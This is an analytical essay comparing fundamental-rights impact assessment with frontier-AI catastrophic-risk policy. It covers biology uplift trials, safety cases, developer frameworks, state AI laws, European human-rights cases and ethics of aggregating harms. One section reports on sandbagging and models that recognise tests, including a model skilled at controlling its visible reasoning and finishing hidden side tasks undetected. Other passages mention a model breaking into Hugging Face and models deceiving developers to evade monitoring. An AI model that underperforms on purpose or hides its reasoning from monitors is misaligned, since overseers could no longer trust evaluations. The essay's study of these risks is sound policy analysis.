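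Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, which it describes as a conservative choice, but not CB-2. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The model's answers also presented practical obstacles as no problem until users challenged this. The company acknowledges some uncertainty about the decision, and its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 had already called the CB-2 question much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic kept the stricter biological safeguards introduced with Mythos 5, including automatic filters on dangerous requests, and gives a version with looser filters only to vetted users.

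MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the CB-2 decision rests mostly on red-teaming, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. That is a small sample to support the claim that a model cannot replace scarce experts. Two of the chemists agreed with each other and a third did not, so a fourth siding with either view would have changed the balance of opinion considerably.

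### What a trial with novices can show

Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial instead of relying on red-teamers' opinions. They divide people at random into two groups, give only one group access to AI, and compare how many in each group complete a task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial in a real laboratory. Most of them work at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed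 the samples didn't know which group they came from.

The main outcome was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result leaves open whether AI helps, because the interval includes a large reduction in success, no effect, and an increase from 6.6 percent without AI to about 17 percent with it, more than two and a half times the rate. The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

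Other results in the trial suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. On one of the three central tasks, growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from text.

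Novices do much better with AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). So an AI developer that tested only knowledge and planning would probably overestimate how much its model helps a beginner with physical laboratory work.

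The wet-lab trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It ended in August 2025, and participants had access to its newest model for less than a week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since models improve and people get better at using them. There is some evidence that models are already improving. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which people using that model made about a third fewer critical errors than people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Every uplift trial is outdated to some degree, because trials take months and the developer will often have a better model by the time the results appear.

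### Safety cases

A laboratory can use a safety case to get from test results to a decision. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not significantly increase the risk of a biological attack". It then sets out the narrower claims that would make the main claim true, and the evidence for each. A reader who disagrees can point to the exact step they think fails.

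AI safety cases mostly use three kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it has the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic uses similar arguments in its system card, although it doesn't present the card as a safety case. For CB-2 it argues that the model lacks the ability, and for CB-1 it relies on safeguards. The Code also requires something close to a safety case, since the laboratory's report must justify its conclusion and state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

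Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but only part of the method. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and its engineers start writing one when they start designing a plant and update it until the plant shuts down. AI safety cases tend to be written after the model is finished and to rest on tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in testing. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

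The Code partly answers this objection. It requires assessment during development and lists filtering training data as a possible safeguard. But nobody can yet explain a frontier model's behaviour from its design the way nuclear engineers can explain why their design prevents an accident. For now, AI developers have to rely more on testing than engineers in other industries do.

### How complete are developers' frameworks?

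*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers in December 2025, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

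All twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Developers often hedged even major commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider", so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept them.

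These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a careful laboratory with a vague document would score badly. The criteria follow an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with that proposal. The ranking may also have changed since the study, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI published its framework for regulators in May.

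*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) examines the methods themselves. Ziosi was also a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. The paper separates problems where scientists have not agreed on an answer, problems where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and problems where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations don't do it. Some affect the first steps of an assessment. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the tools and software people connect it to. Most organisations also do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Existing AI risk standards offer limited help because they were mostly written for narrow systems, such as the bank's scoring software.

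### Capability as a proxy for risk

A capable model is not necessarily dangerous, because a biological attack also requires someone to want to carry it out, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and avoid arrest. Capability tests cover only some of these conditions.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 20 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a new model raises each one's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.02 to 0.06 a year. A perfect uplift trial would establish the threefold increase but not the number of people who try. If that number could be anywhere from 2 to 200, the expected number of attacks with the model could be from 0.006 to 0.6 a year.

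Developers can reply that capability is the part of risk they can measure before release, and that they do consider the other parts. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses the company's models together with the safeguards around them. The Code also requires an estimate of the probability of harm, not just a capability score. But that estimate depends on knowing which conditions could trigger catastrophic risks, and the World Internet Conference calls these "insufficiently understood". A capability threshold is therefore better seen as a signal to add safeguards than as a measurement of risk.

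### Marginal risk and the shifting baseline

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as the internet or models people can already use. This approach is appealing because withholding a model prevents very little if an equally capable one is already free to download. The Code applies this reasoning in one place, where it exempts a laboratory from its requirement to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is publicly available.

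A laboratory that compares each model only with the previous one can miss a large cumulative increase in risk, because the baseline rises with each model. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task using only the internet, and each new model multiplies the success rate by 1.5. Each comparison will show the rate rising by half, but after four models about 25 percent of novices will succeed, five times as many as at the start.

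A fixed baseline keeps the comparison from getting easier as models improve. Anthropic's definition of CB-2 gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Code takes a middle course by reducing some duties for a model that is similar to a "safe reference model", but only if the reference model was on the market before the Code appeared or has itself been through the full assessment. Small increases in ability can still add up, because the Code lets laboratories disregard those that do not materially increase the risk.

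Stelling and colleagues found that several developers also use other companies' risk as a baseline for their own, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions.

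Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would make the world less safe. But every developer can make the same argument about its competitors, and if they all did, no threshold would make any of them pause. The argument supports common rules much better than it supports letting each company judge itself against the rest.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may detect that it is being tested, for instance because the task is unusually tidy or the people in it are obviously fictional, and might then behave differently than it would in real use. It might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and this would make a dangerous model look safe. The problem is worse in tests for loss of control, because they are meant to show how the model chooses to act when it believes its actions have real effects.

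The Code requires testers to minimise the risk that a model hides an ability during testing, and names further training on the task as one technique. A little training may bring out the hidden ability. Testers can also compare versions from different stages of training, since a sudden drop in scores would be suspicious. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos 5.1, including a helpful-only version that refused or underperformed on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. The company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

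Anthropic also found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company. However, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, so a clean result from it is weaker evidence than the same result from a model that couldn't have hidden anything. Under Anthropic's policy, once AI does much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

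### Self-assessment

The developer chooses the scenarios, writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model, and it loses money if it decides not to. A bank has the same conflict of interest when it carries out a FRIA, but a developer's mistake could affect far more people, and fewer outsiders have the skills and equipment to find it.

Developers have good reason to be involved in testing, both because they know the model best and because proper testing uses versions without safeguards, which would be dangerous to hand out widely. The Code also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless the model is similar to a safe reference model or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The evaluators must be financially independent of the developer and must get enough time and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.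 The developer must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did.

Anthropic ran most of its September tests itself but also used outside testers, including METR, an independent evaluation group whose findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Independent checks inside the companies were weak when Stelling and colleagues assessed them, with seven of the twelve developers scoring zero on involving internal auditors. Signatories to the Code are now expected to give responsibility for monitoring risk to a senior executive who is not also in charge of research or products.

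The exception for laboratories that cannot find a qualified evaluator could be important, because few people can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and many of those who can already work for the developers. A laboratory that uses the exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it sets that allowance itself.

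## What does each assessment count as one harm?

A bank and a laboratory could both assess two AI systems honestly and carefully and still disagree about which is worse, because they count different things as one harm. A court can find an infringement of rights in a single person's case, while the American laws on catastrophic risk count only events above a set size.

### One person's case

The Finnish tribunal that ruled against a credit company in 2018 did not need to know how many other people the company had treated the same way. The European Court of Human Rights likewise hears anyone who claims to be the victim of a violation. Since 2010 it has been able to reject a case if the applicant suffered no "significant disadvantage", which mostly removes disputes over small sums. This minimum depends on how much the applicant lost, regardless of how many other people were affected.

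Rights law can also treat a danger as a harm. In *Kolyadenko v. Russia* (2012), a sudden release of water from a reservoir flooded homes in Vladivostok. The applicants survived, but the Court held that Russia had violated their right to life by failing to protect them. They were easy to identify because they lived downstream, but nobody can identify in advance the people a model might endanger by helping someone start a pandemic.

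### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The text of the law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also limits what the model must have done. It must have:

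- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude many harms. If a hacker directs a model step by step and does $2 billion of damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition because a human was overseeing the model. If a model gives bad medical advice that kills 500 patients one at a time, the deaths fall outside it too, because they don't come from a single incident and giving bad medical advice isn't on the list of conduct. The law also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form without an AI model.

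The definition sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. The risk must be "material", a word the law does not define. Two developers could therefore agree that their models have a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster but disagree about whether that counts as a catastrophic risk.

New York's original RAISE Act covered death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the definition is the same as California's. Illinois followed in July with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier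 AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The agreement among the three states therefore shows that they wanted matching rules, not that each independently concluded that 50 was the right number.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for the incidents that developers must report. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and this injures one person, that is a "critical safety incident". The term also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. This lets the state learn from near misses, which it couldn't do if developers reported only events with more than 50 casualties.

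OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. This threshold omits the serious injuries that the state laws count, though OpenAI presents it as an example of severe harm rather than a full definition. The Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own approach, reserves the term "severe harm" for much larger events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. 500 deaths would therefore meet only the first threshold.

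| | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same | Same | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Same | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |

The last row may soon change. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI's Astra model may have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to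 Astra*, the company still applied the existing standard of severe harm when it decided to release Astra in September.

A size threshold does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable. OpenAI says that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Legislators can also argue that ordinary criminal and liability law already applies when an AI system injures ten people. These are reasonable defences as long as someone assesses the smaller harms.

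### Why each right keeps its own score

Mantelero's method forbids combining the scores for different rights into an index, so the bank in the earlier example did not average its results for non-discrimination and data protection. In Mantelero's credit-scoring example, a lender cannot offset discrimination against some applicants by protecting applicants' data very well.

Averaging would also be easy to manipulate. Suppose an assessor numbered the four levels from 1 (low) to 4 (very high) and took the mean. Software with a very high impact on non-discrimination and a low impact on four other rights would score 1.6, which rounds to medium. If the assessor then added five more rights that the software hardly affects, the mean would fall to 1.3, which rounds to low, even though the software would be just as discriminatory as before.

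A more basic reason is that the benefits and the harms go to different people. Good encryption helps every applicant a little, but someone refused a mortgage because of their postcode gets nothing extra from it. The drawback is that a bank can't use the rule to choose between software that is better for privacy and software that is better for equality. It has to decide by argument, for instance by applying the proportionality test.

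Mantelero also measures exposure as a share of the affected group, not as an absolute number. This protects small minorities, because a system that harms all 300 members of a community gets a very high rating even though 300 is a small number nationally. But harm to 2 people out of 100 also gets the same exposure rating as harm to 20,000 out of 1,000,000.

### Expected loss

Insurers and safety engineers usually compare risks by expected loss. They multiply the size of each possible harm by its probability, then add up the results. All the harms have to be measured in one unit, such as deaths or euros, and the total doesn't depend on who suffers them.

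In one invented case, System A checks 1,000,000 benefit claimants a year for fraud and wrongly flags 20,000 of them, who lose €2,000 each. In another, Model B is a frontier model with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 1 million people.

System A's expected loss is 20,000 × €2,000, or €40 million a year, with no deaths. Model B's is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 deaths a year. Model B is worse if preventing a death is worth more than €400,000, and governments in rich countries typically value it at several million. At €4 million per death, Model B's expected loss is €400 million a year, ten times System A's.

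That result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If Model B's true chance is below 1 in 100,000, System A becomes the worse of the two. The figure of 100 deaths is also an average that no actual year would match, since nobody would die in 9,999 years out of 10,000.

System A's harm does not count under SB 53. The system kills nobody, and its losses would take more than twenty years to reach a billion dollars, so they would hardly be a single incident. Wrongly flagging a claimant is also not on the list of conduct, and fraud-detection software is unlikely to be a frontier model. Model B's harm is far above the size threshold, and it counts if the model contributes in one of the listed ways, such as by helping to make the weapon.

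The rights method gives a third answer. These are the ratings an assessor might reach with the bank's matrix:

| | System A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high: the errors happen every year | Low |
| Exposure | Low: 2 percent of claimants | Low: a tiny share of the world's population |
| Likelihood | Medium | Low |
| Gravity | High: a false accusation and a lost €2,000 | Very high |
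| Effort | Medium: claimants can appeal | Very high: death is irreversible |
| Severity | Medium | Very high |
| **Overall impact** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

The matrix therefore gives the two cases the same rating, although their expected losses differ by a factor of ten. Changing Model B's probability might not change its rating, because an assessor could put both 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000,000 in the lowest band. Model B's expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year at the first probability and one at the second. Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by giving their bands numbers. They require failures that would destroy an aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Mantelero's scale has no numbers, which matters little when harms are common, as in credit scoring, but makes it unsuitable for very rare disasters.

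Expected loss also doesn't measure how harm is distributed between groups. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 people whom System A wrongly flags belong to a group of 50,000 foreign claimants. Then the system wrongly flags 30 percent of foreign claimants and about 0.5 percent of everyone else. The expected loss is still €40 million. In the rights assessment, however, exposure for the foreign claimants rises to high, which raises likelihood to very high and the overall impact on non-discrimination to high.

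### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Something like System A happened in the Netherlands. From about 2005 to 2019, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. From 2013 it used a model to choose which applications officials would check, and Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. When officials found a mistake, even a missing signature, they often demanded a whole year's benefits back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

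This was an enormous harm if we count infringements. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. The victims would include foreign parents whom the model scored but officials never investigated. They lost no money, but the state treated them as more suspicious because of their nationality.

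This harm would not count under SB 53's definition, even if a frontier model had done the same job. The financial total might have been large enough, since compensation has cost the state billions of euros, though this includes damages as well as the money it wrongly took. But the harm came from thousands of separate decisions over many years, and officials rather than the model made the demands.

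The scandal also shows that reviewing one case at a time can miss a pattern of harm. Many parents went to court, but for years judges upheld the tax authority's demands. The country's highest administrative court changed its reading of the law only in October 2019. Each judge saw a parent who could not document some costs, and the pattern became clear only when lawyers, journalists and members of parliament compared many cases. An assessment of the software alone would probably have caught the use of nationality but missed the practice of reclaiming a whole year's money, which made a false flag so ruinous.

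### Can harms to different people be added together?

Expected loss assumes that harms to different people add up. The philosopher John Taurek rejected this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, a supply of a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He would toss a coin to give all six an equal chance, because each stands to lose one life and no one would suffer five deaths.

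Few philosophers accept the coin toss. Frances Kamm and others object that if the choice between saving one person and saving another is a tie, a second person on one side should break it, because otherwise we decide as though that person were not there.

T. M. Scanlon accepts this argument but still limits how far harms can add up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to each person affected. Each person can object only on their own behalf, so we compare complaints one by one and do not pool them. In Scanlon's example, Jones, a technician, is trapped under equipment at a television station and is getting painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as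 Jones's.

Most people agree about Jones, and much of rights law follows similar reasoning. A benefits agency could not justify falsely accusing one claimant of fraud because it saves ten million taxpayers a cent each, even though the total saving of €100,000 is far more than the claimant lost.

It is hard to say where adding up should stop. It seems right to save a thousand people from losing both legs rather than one person from death. It also seems right to save a million people from losing a foot rather than the thousand from losing their legs. If we continue with slightly smaller harms and many more people, we end up letting someone die to prevent a vast number of headaches. Scanlon has to stop the sequence somewhere, and at that point a small difference in severity matters more than any number of people.

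Contractualists, the philosophers who share Scanlon's approach, also disagree about risk. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) defends the ex ante view, that we should discount each person's complaint by that person's chance of being harmed. Sophia Reibetanz's *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998) defends the ex post view, that we should not discount complaints this way if we know that someone will be harmed. On this view, the eventual victim's complaint is as strong as the harm itself, even though nobody knows yet who the victim will be.

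Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of recovering fully and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Many parents would choose the second for their own child, so on the ex ante view a government may choose it for everyone. But about a thousand children will then die, and on the ex post view their complaint is stronger than any complaint about a limp.

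Both views have awkward consequences. If a small enough chance of harm makes a complaint weak, as the ex ante view holds, then it seems a state could force a few people, chosen by lottery, into lethal medical experiments that benefit everyone. Frick replies that a policy must be justifiable at every stage, including after the lottery, when the victims know who they are. The ex post view has trouble justifying ordinary activities such as air travel, which are certain to kill someone eventually.

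System A and Model B rank in opposite orders under these views. The figures below again use €4 million per death. A contractualist would not put a price on complaints, but a common unit makes the comparison easier.

| What we compare | System A | Model B | Which is worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | €40 million | €400 million | Model B |
| Expected loss for each person at risk (ex ante) | €40 | €0.05 | System A |
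| Worst individual loss × chance that anyone suffers it (ex post, discounted) | €2,000 | €400 | System A |
| Worst individual loss if the harm occurs (ex post, undiscounted) | €2,000 | €4 million | Model B |

The second row spreads Model B's risk over 8 billion people, giving each a 1 in 80 million chance of dying from it in a given year. A System A claimant has a 2 percent chance of losing €2,000. The third row is for people who accept the ex post view but think a harm that will probably never happen should count for less than a certain one.

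Neither ex post row depends on how many people Model B would kill. A model with the same chance of killing just one person would get the same figures, which is very hard to accept. The last row is also the same if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion, so anyone who relied on it would have to forbid almost everything. An assessment of catastrophic risk therefore has to add up harms in some way. But the case of Jones is just as strong a reason not to let an agency defend discrimination by pointing to its total savings. It makes sense to add up harms when deciding how much effort to put into preventing a pandemic, but not when someone uses small gains to many people to excuse seriously wronging a few.

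### When small harms add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that small harms can lead to a catastrophe. A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as an AI system far more capable than humans seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, these disruptions include manipulation, surveillance, economic instability and infringements of rights, so the harms in a FRIA would contribute to the catastrophe.

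Adding up the harms can't capture this, because they make each other worse. Suppose a country's courts can hear 100,000 benefit appeals a year, and every person whom a system like System A wrongly flags appeals. Five such systems would use all of that capacity. With a sixth, 20,000 people a year would get no hearing, and the backlog would grow every year. Each agency would still report in its assessment that claimants can appeal, and the six expected losses, calculated separately, would total €240 million without including the failure of the courts.

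Catastrophe thresholds would also miss a gradual loss of trust in courts, because it involves no single incident. OpenAI's criteria for the risks it tracks most closely would tend to exclude it, since they require a risk to be measurable and its harm to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of trust is hard to measure, and it may look reversible for a long time.

Critics can object that the idea is too flexible, since almost any harm could be a small step towards collapse. Societies also recover from a great deal, and Kasirzadeh offers a scenario rather than an estimate of how likely collapse is. These are good reasons not to call every biased algorithm an existential risk. But a build-up of harms could still be missed, because System A's operator assesses only System A, and the developer of a frontier model looks mainly for sudden disasters. The national market surveillance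 authorities will be better placed to notice a build-up, since they will receive every FRIA in their country, but Article 27 does not require them to read the assessments together.

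## Who has to prove what?

Whichever harms an assessment counts, the evidence will often be inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rights law can act without proof of harm, and catastrophe policy usually needs more than a mere possibility, although people who contrast the two approaches tend to say the opposite. Dutch judges stopped a fraud-detection programme without finding that it had wrongly accused anyone, and none of the three American state laws on frontier AI lets officials block a model just because it might be dangerous.

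### Interference first, then justification

In a human rights case against a state, the claimant has to show that the state interfered with a right. The state must then justify the interference, using the proportionality test or its close equivalent under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the evidence on justification is inconclusive, the state should lose.

This happened to a Dutch system called SyRI, which looked for benefit and tax fraud. It could link people's records from 17 categories of data, compare them with a risk model, and report people who seemed worth investigating. Civil rights groups sued, with support from the trade union federation FNV. The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, but disputed the groups' claim that it was a dragnet that used deep learning. It described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing files.

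In *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), The Hague District Court said it was "unable to assess the correctness of the position of the State" because the state had withheld SyRI's risk model and indicators. The state argued that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection if it disclosed them. The court assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not yet use deep learning. But because it could not see the model and no safeguard made up for the secrecy, it could not conclude that the interference with private life was always proportionate. It ruled that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life.

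The state also did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them, and it could keep a report on them for two years. Human Rights Watch (2020) points out that people under suspicion could hardly challenge a decision to investigate them without knowing how the model worked. According to Privacy First, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. But another court might be more deferential. OpenGlobalRights suggests that the judges may have reviewed the law so thoroughly because parliament had passed it without meaningful debate.

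### Statistics that shift the burden

Discrimination is harder to prove than an interference with private life, because the claimant has to show that others were treated better and that the reason was, for example, ethnic origin. Article 8 of the EU's race equality directive of 2000 (Directive 2000/43/EC) addresses this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the respondent must prove that there was none. The directive covers employment, education and services such as loans, but the rule does not apply in criminal cases.

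The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007). The applicants were 18 Roma children from Ostrava whom the authorities had put in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. They could not prove that any official had meant to discriminate. Instead they relied on figures from the city's head teachers, which showed that about 50 percent of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8 percent of other pupils. A Roma child was therefore more than 27 times as likely to be in one.

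A smaller panel of the Court had rejected the case in 2006, reasoning that it had to look at the individual children and not the general pattern. The Grand Chamber reversed that decision, holding that statistics can be enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination if they appear reliable and significant on critical examination. The government disputed the figures but produced no better ones. It then tried to justify the placements by citing psychological tests and parents' consent, but the Court found that the tests might have been biased against Roma children and that the parents had not known enough to give informed consent. Because the Court found that the system discriminated against Roma children as a group, it did not need to examine each child's case.

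The bank's test results could have the same effect. The first version of its software would have refused 12 percent of reliable borrowers in the minority postcodes and 5 percent of those elsewhere. If a refused applicant showed a court these figures, the bank might have to prove that the difference had a legitimate aim and that no milder method would achieve it. But EU law sets no fixed ratio at which the burden shifts, and the disparity looks smaller when measured by acceptance rates, which were 88 percent for the first group and 95 percent for the second, a ratio of 0.93. The software would easily pass a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination.

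A bigger obstacle for the applicant is that only the bank has the figures. The EU's Court of Justice has reduced this problem in several cases. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer's pay system was so opaque that women could not see why they earned less on average than men, and the Court held that the employer had to prove the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the file on the person hired, but that an employer's refusal to give any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. In 2025, it ruled for an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, holding that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result.

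The presumption does not require an identifiable victim. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian firm that fitted garage doors had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. An equality body sued, although it could not name anyone the firm had turned away. The Court of Justice held that the statement could be enough to make the firm prove it did not discriminate.

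### Harm that has not happened yet

Rights law can also apply before anyone is hurt. In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not extradite a man to Virginia, where he faced years on death row. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the court explained that the applicant in such cases must show substantial grounds for believing that there is a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, and the government must then dispel any doubts. As in discrimination law, a plausible case is enough to shift the burden of proof, though here the harm may never happen.

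States must also protect people from one another. *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil and eventually shot the boy and killed his father. The Court held that the police violate the right to life if three things are true:

- they knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person;
- they had the power to act;
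- they failed to take reasonable measures that might have avoided the risk.

The family lost because it could not show that the police should have recognised such a risk before the shooting.

The *Osman* test is hard to meet for risks from frontier AI. A pandemic's victims, for example, cannot be identified in advance, and few people would call the risk immediate. Later cases have loosened both conditions somewhat. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), the Court accepted that a state can owe a duty to the public at large when it lets violent prisoners out on leave. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), it held that the police must carry out a proactive and comprehensive risk assessment when someone reports domestic violence, and that "immediate" should allow for the way such violence tends to recur and escalate. But the applicants lost both cases because the authorities had acted reasonably on what they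 knew.

The Court went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. The Court found a violation of Article 8 because Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or any other quantified limit on its emissions, and had missed its 2020 target. It was enough that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of reducing the harm. The association did not have to prove that better Swiss policy would have prevented any particular harm. The Court also rejected the argument that one country's emissions are too small to matter.

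This is close to a laboratory's task under catastrophe policy, which is to set limits in advance and keep to them. But the case is hard to apply to AI, because the judges could rely on decades of climate science that Switzerland did not dispute, and no similar agreement exists about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The judges also stressed that climate change called for its own approach. They let only the association bring the claim, because none of the four women who had applied as individuals had shown that climate change affected her intensely enough.

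### What the law asks of frontier developers

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on transparency (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A developer must follow the safety framework it publishes but does not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

If California thinks a developer has broken its own framework, the state has to prove it in court. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. It would be very hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to "consider" a pause. Because companies can only violate commitments they have made, the law gives them a reason to promise less.

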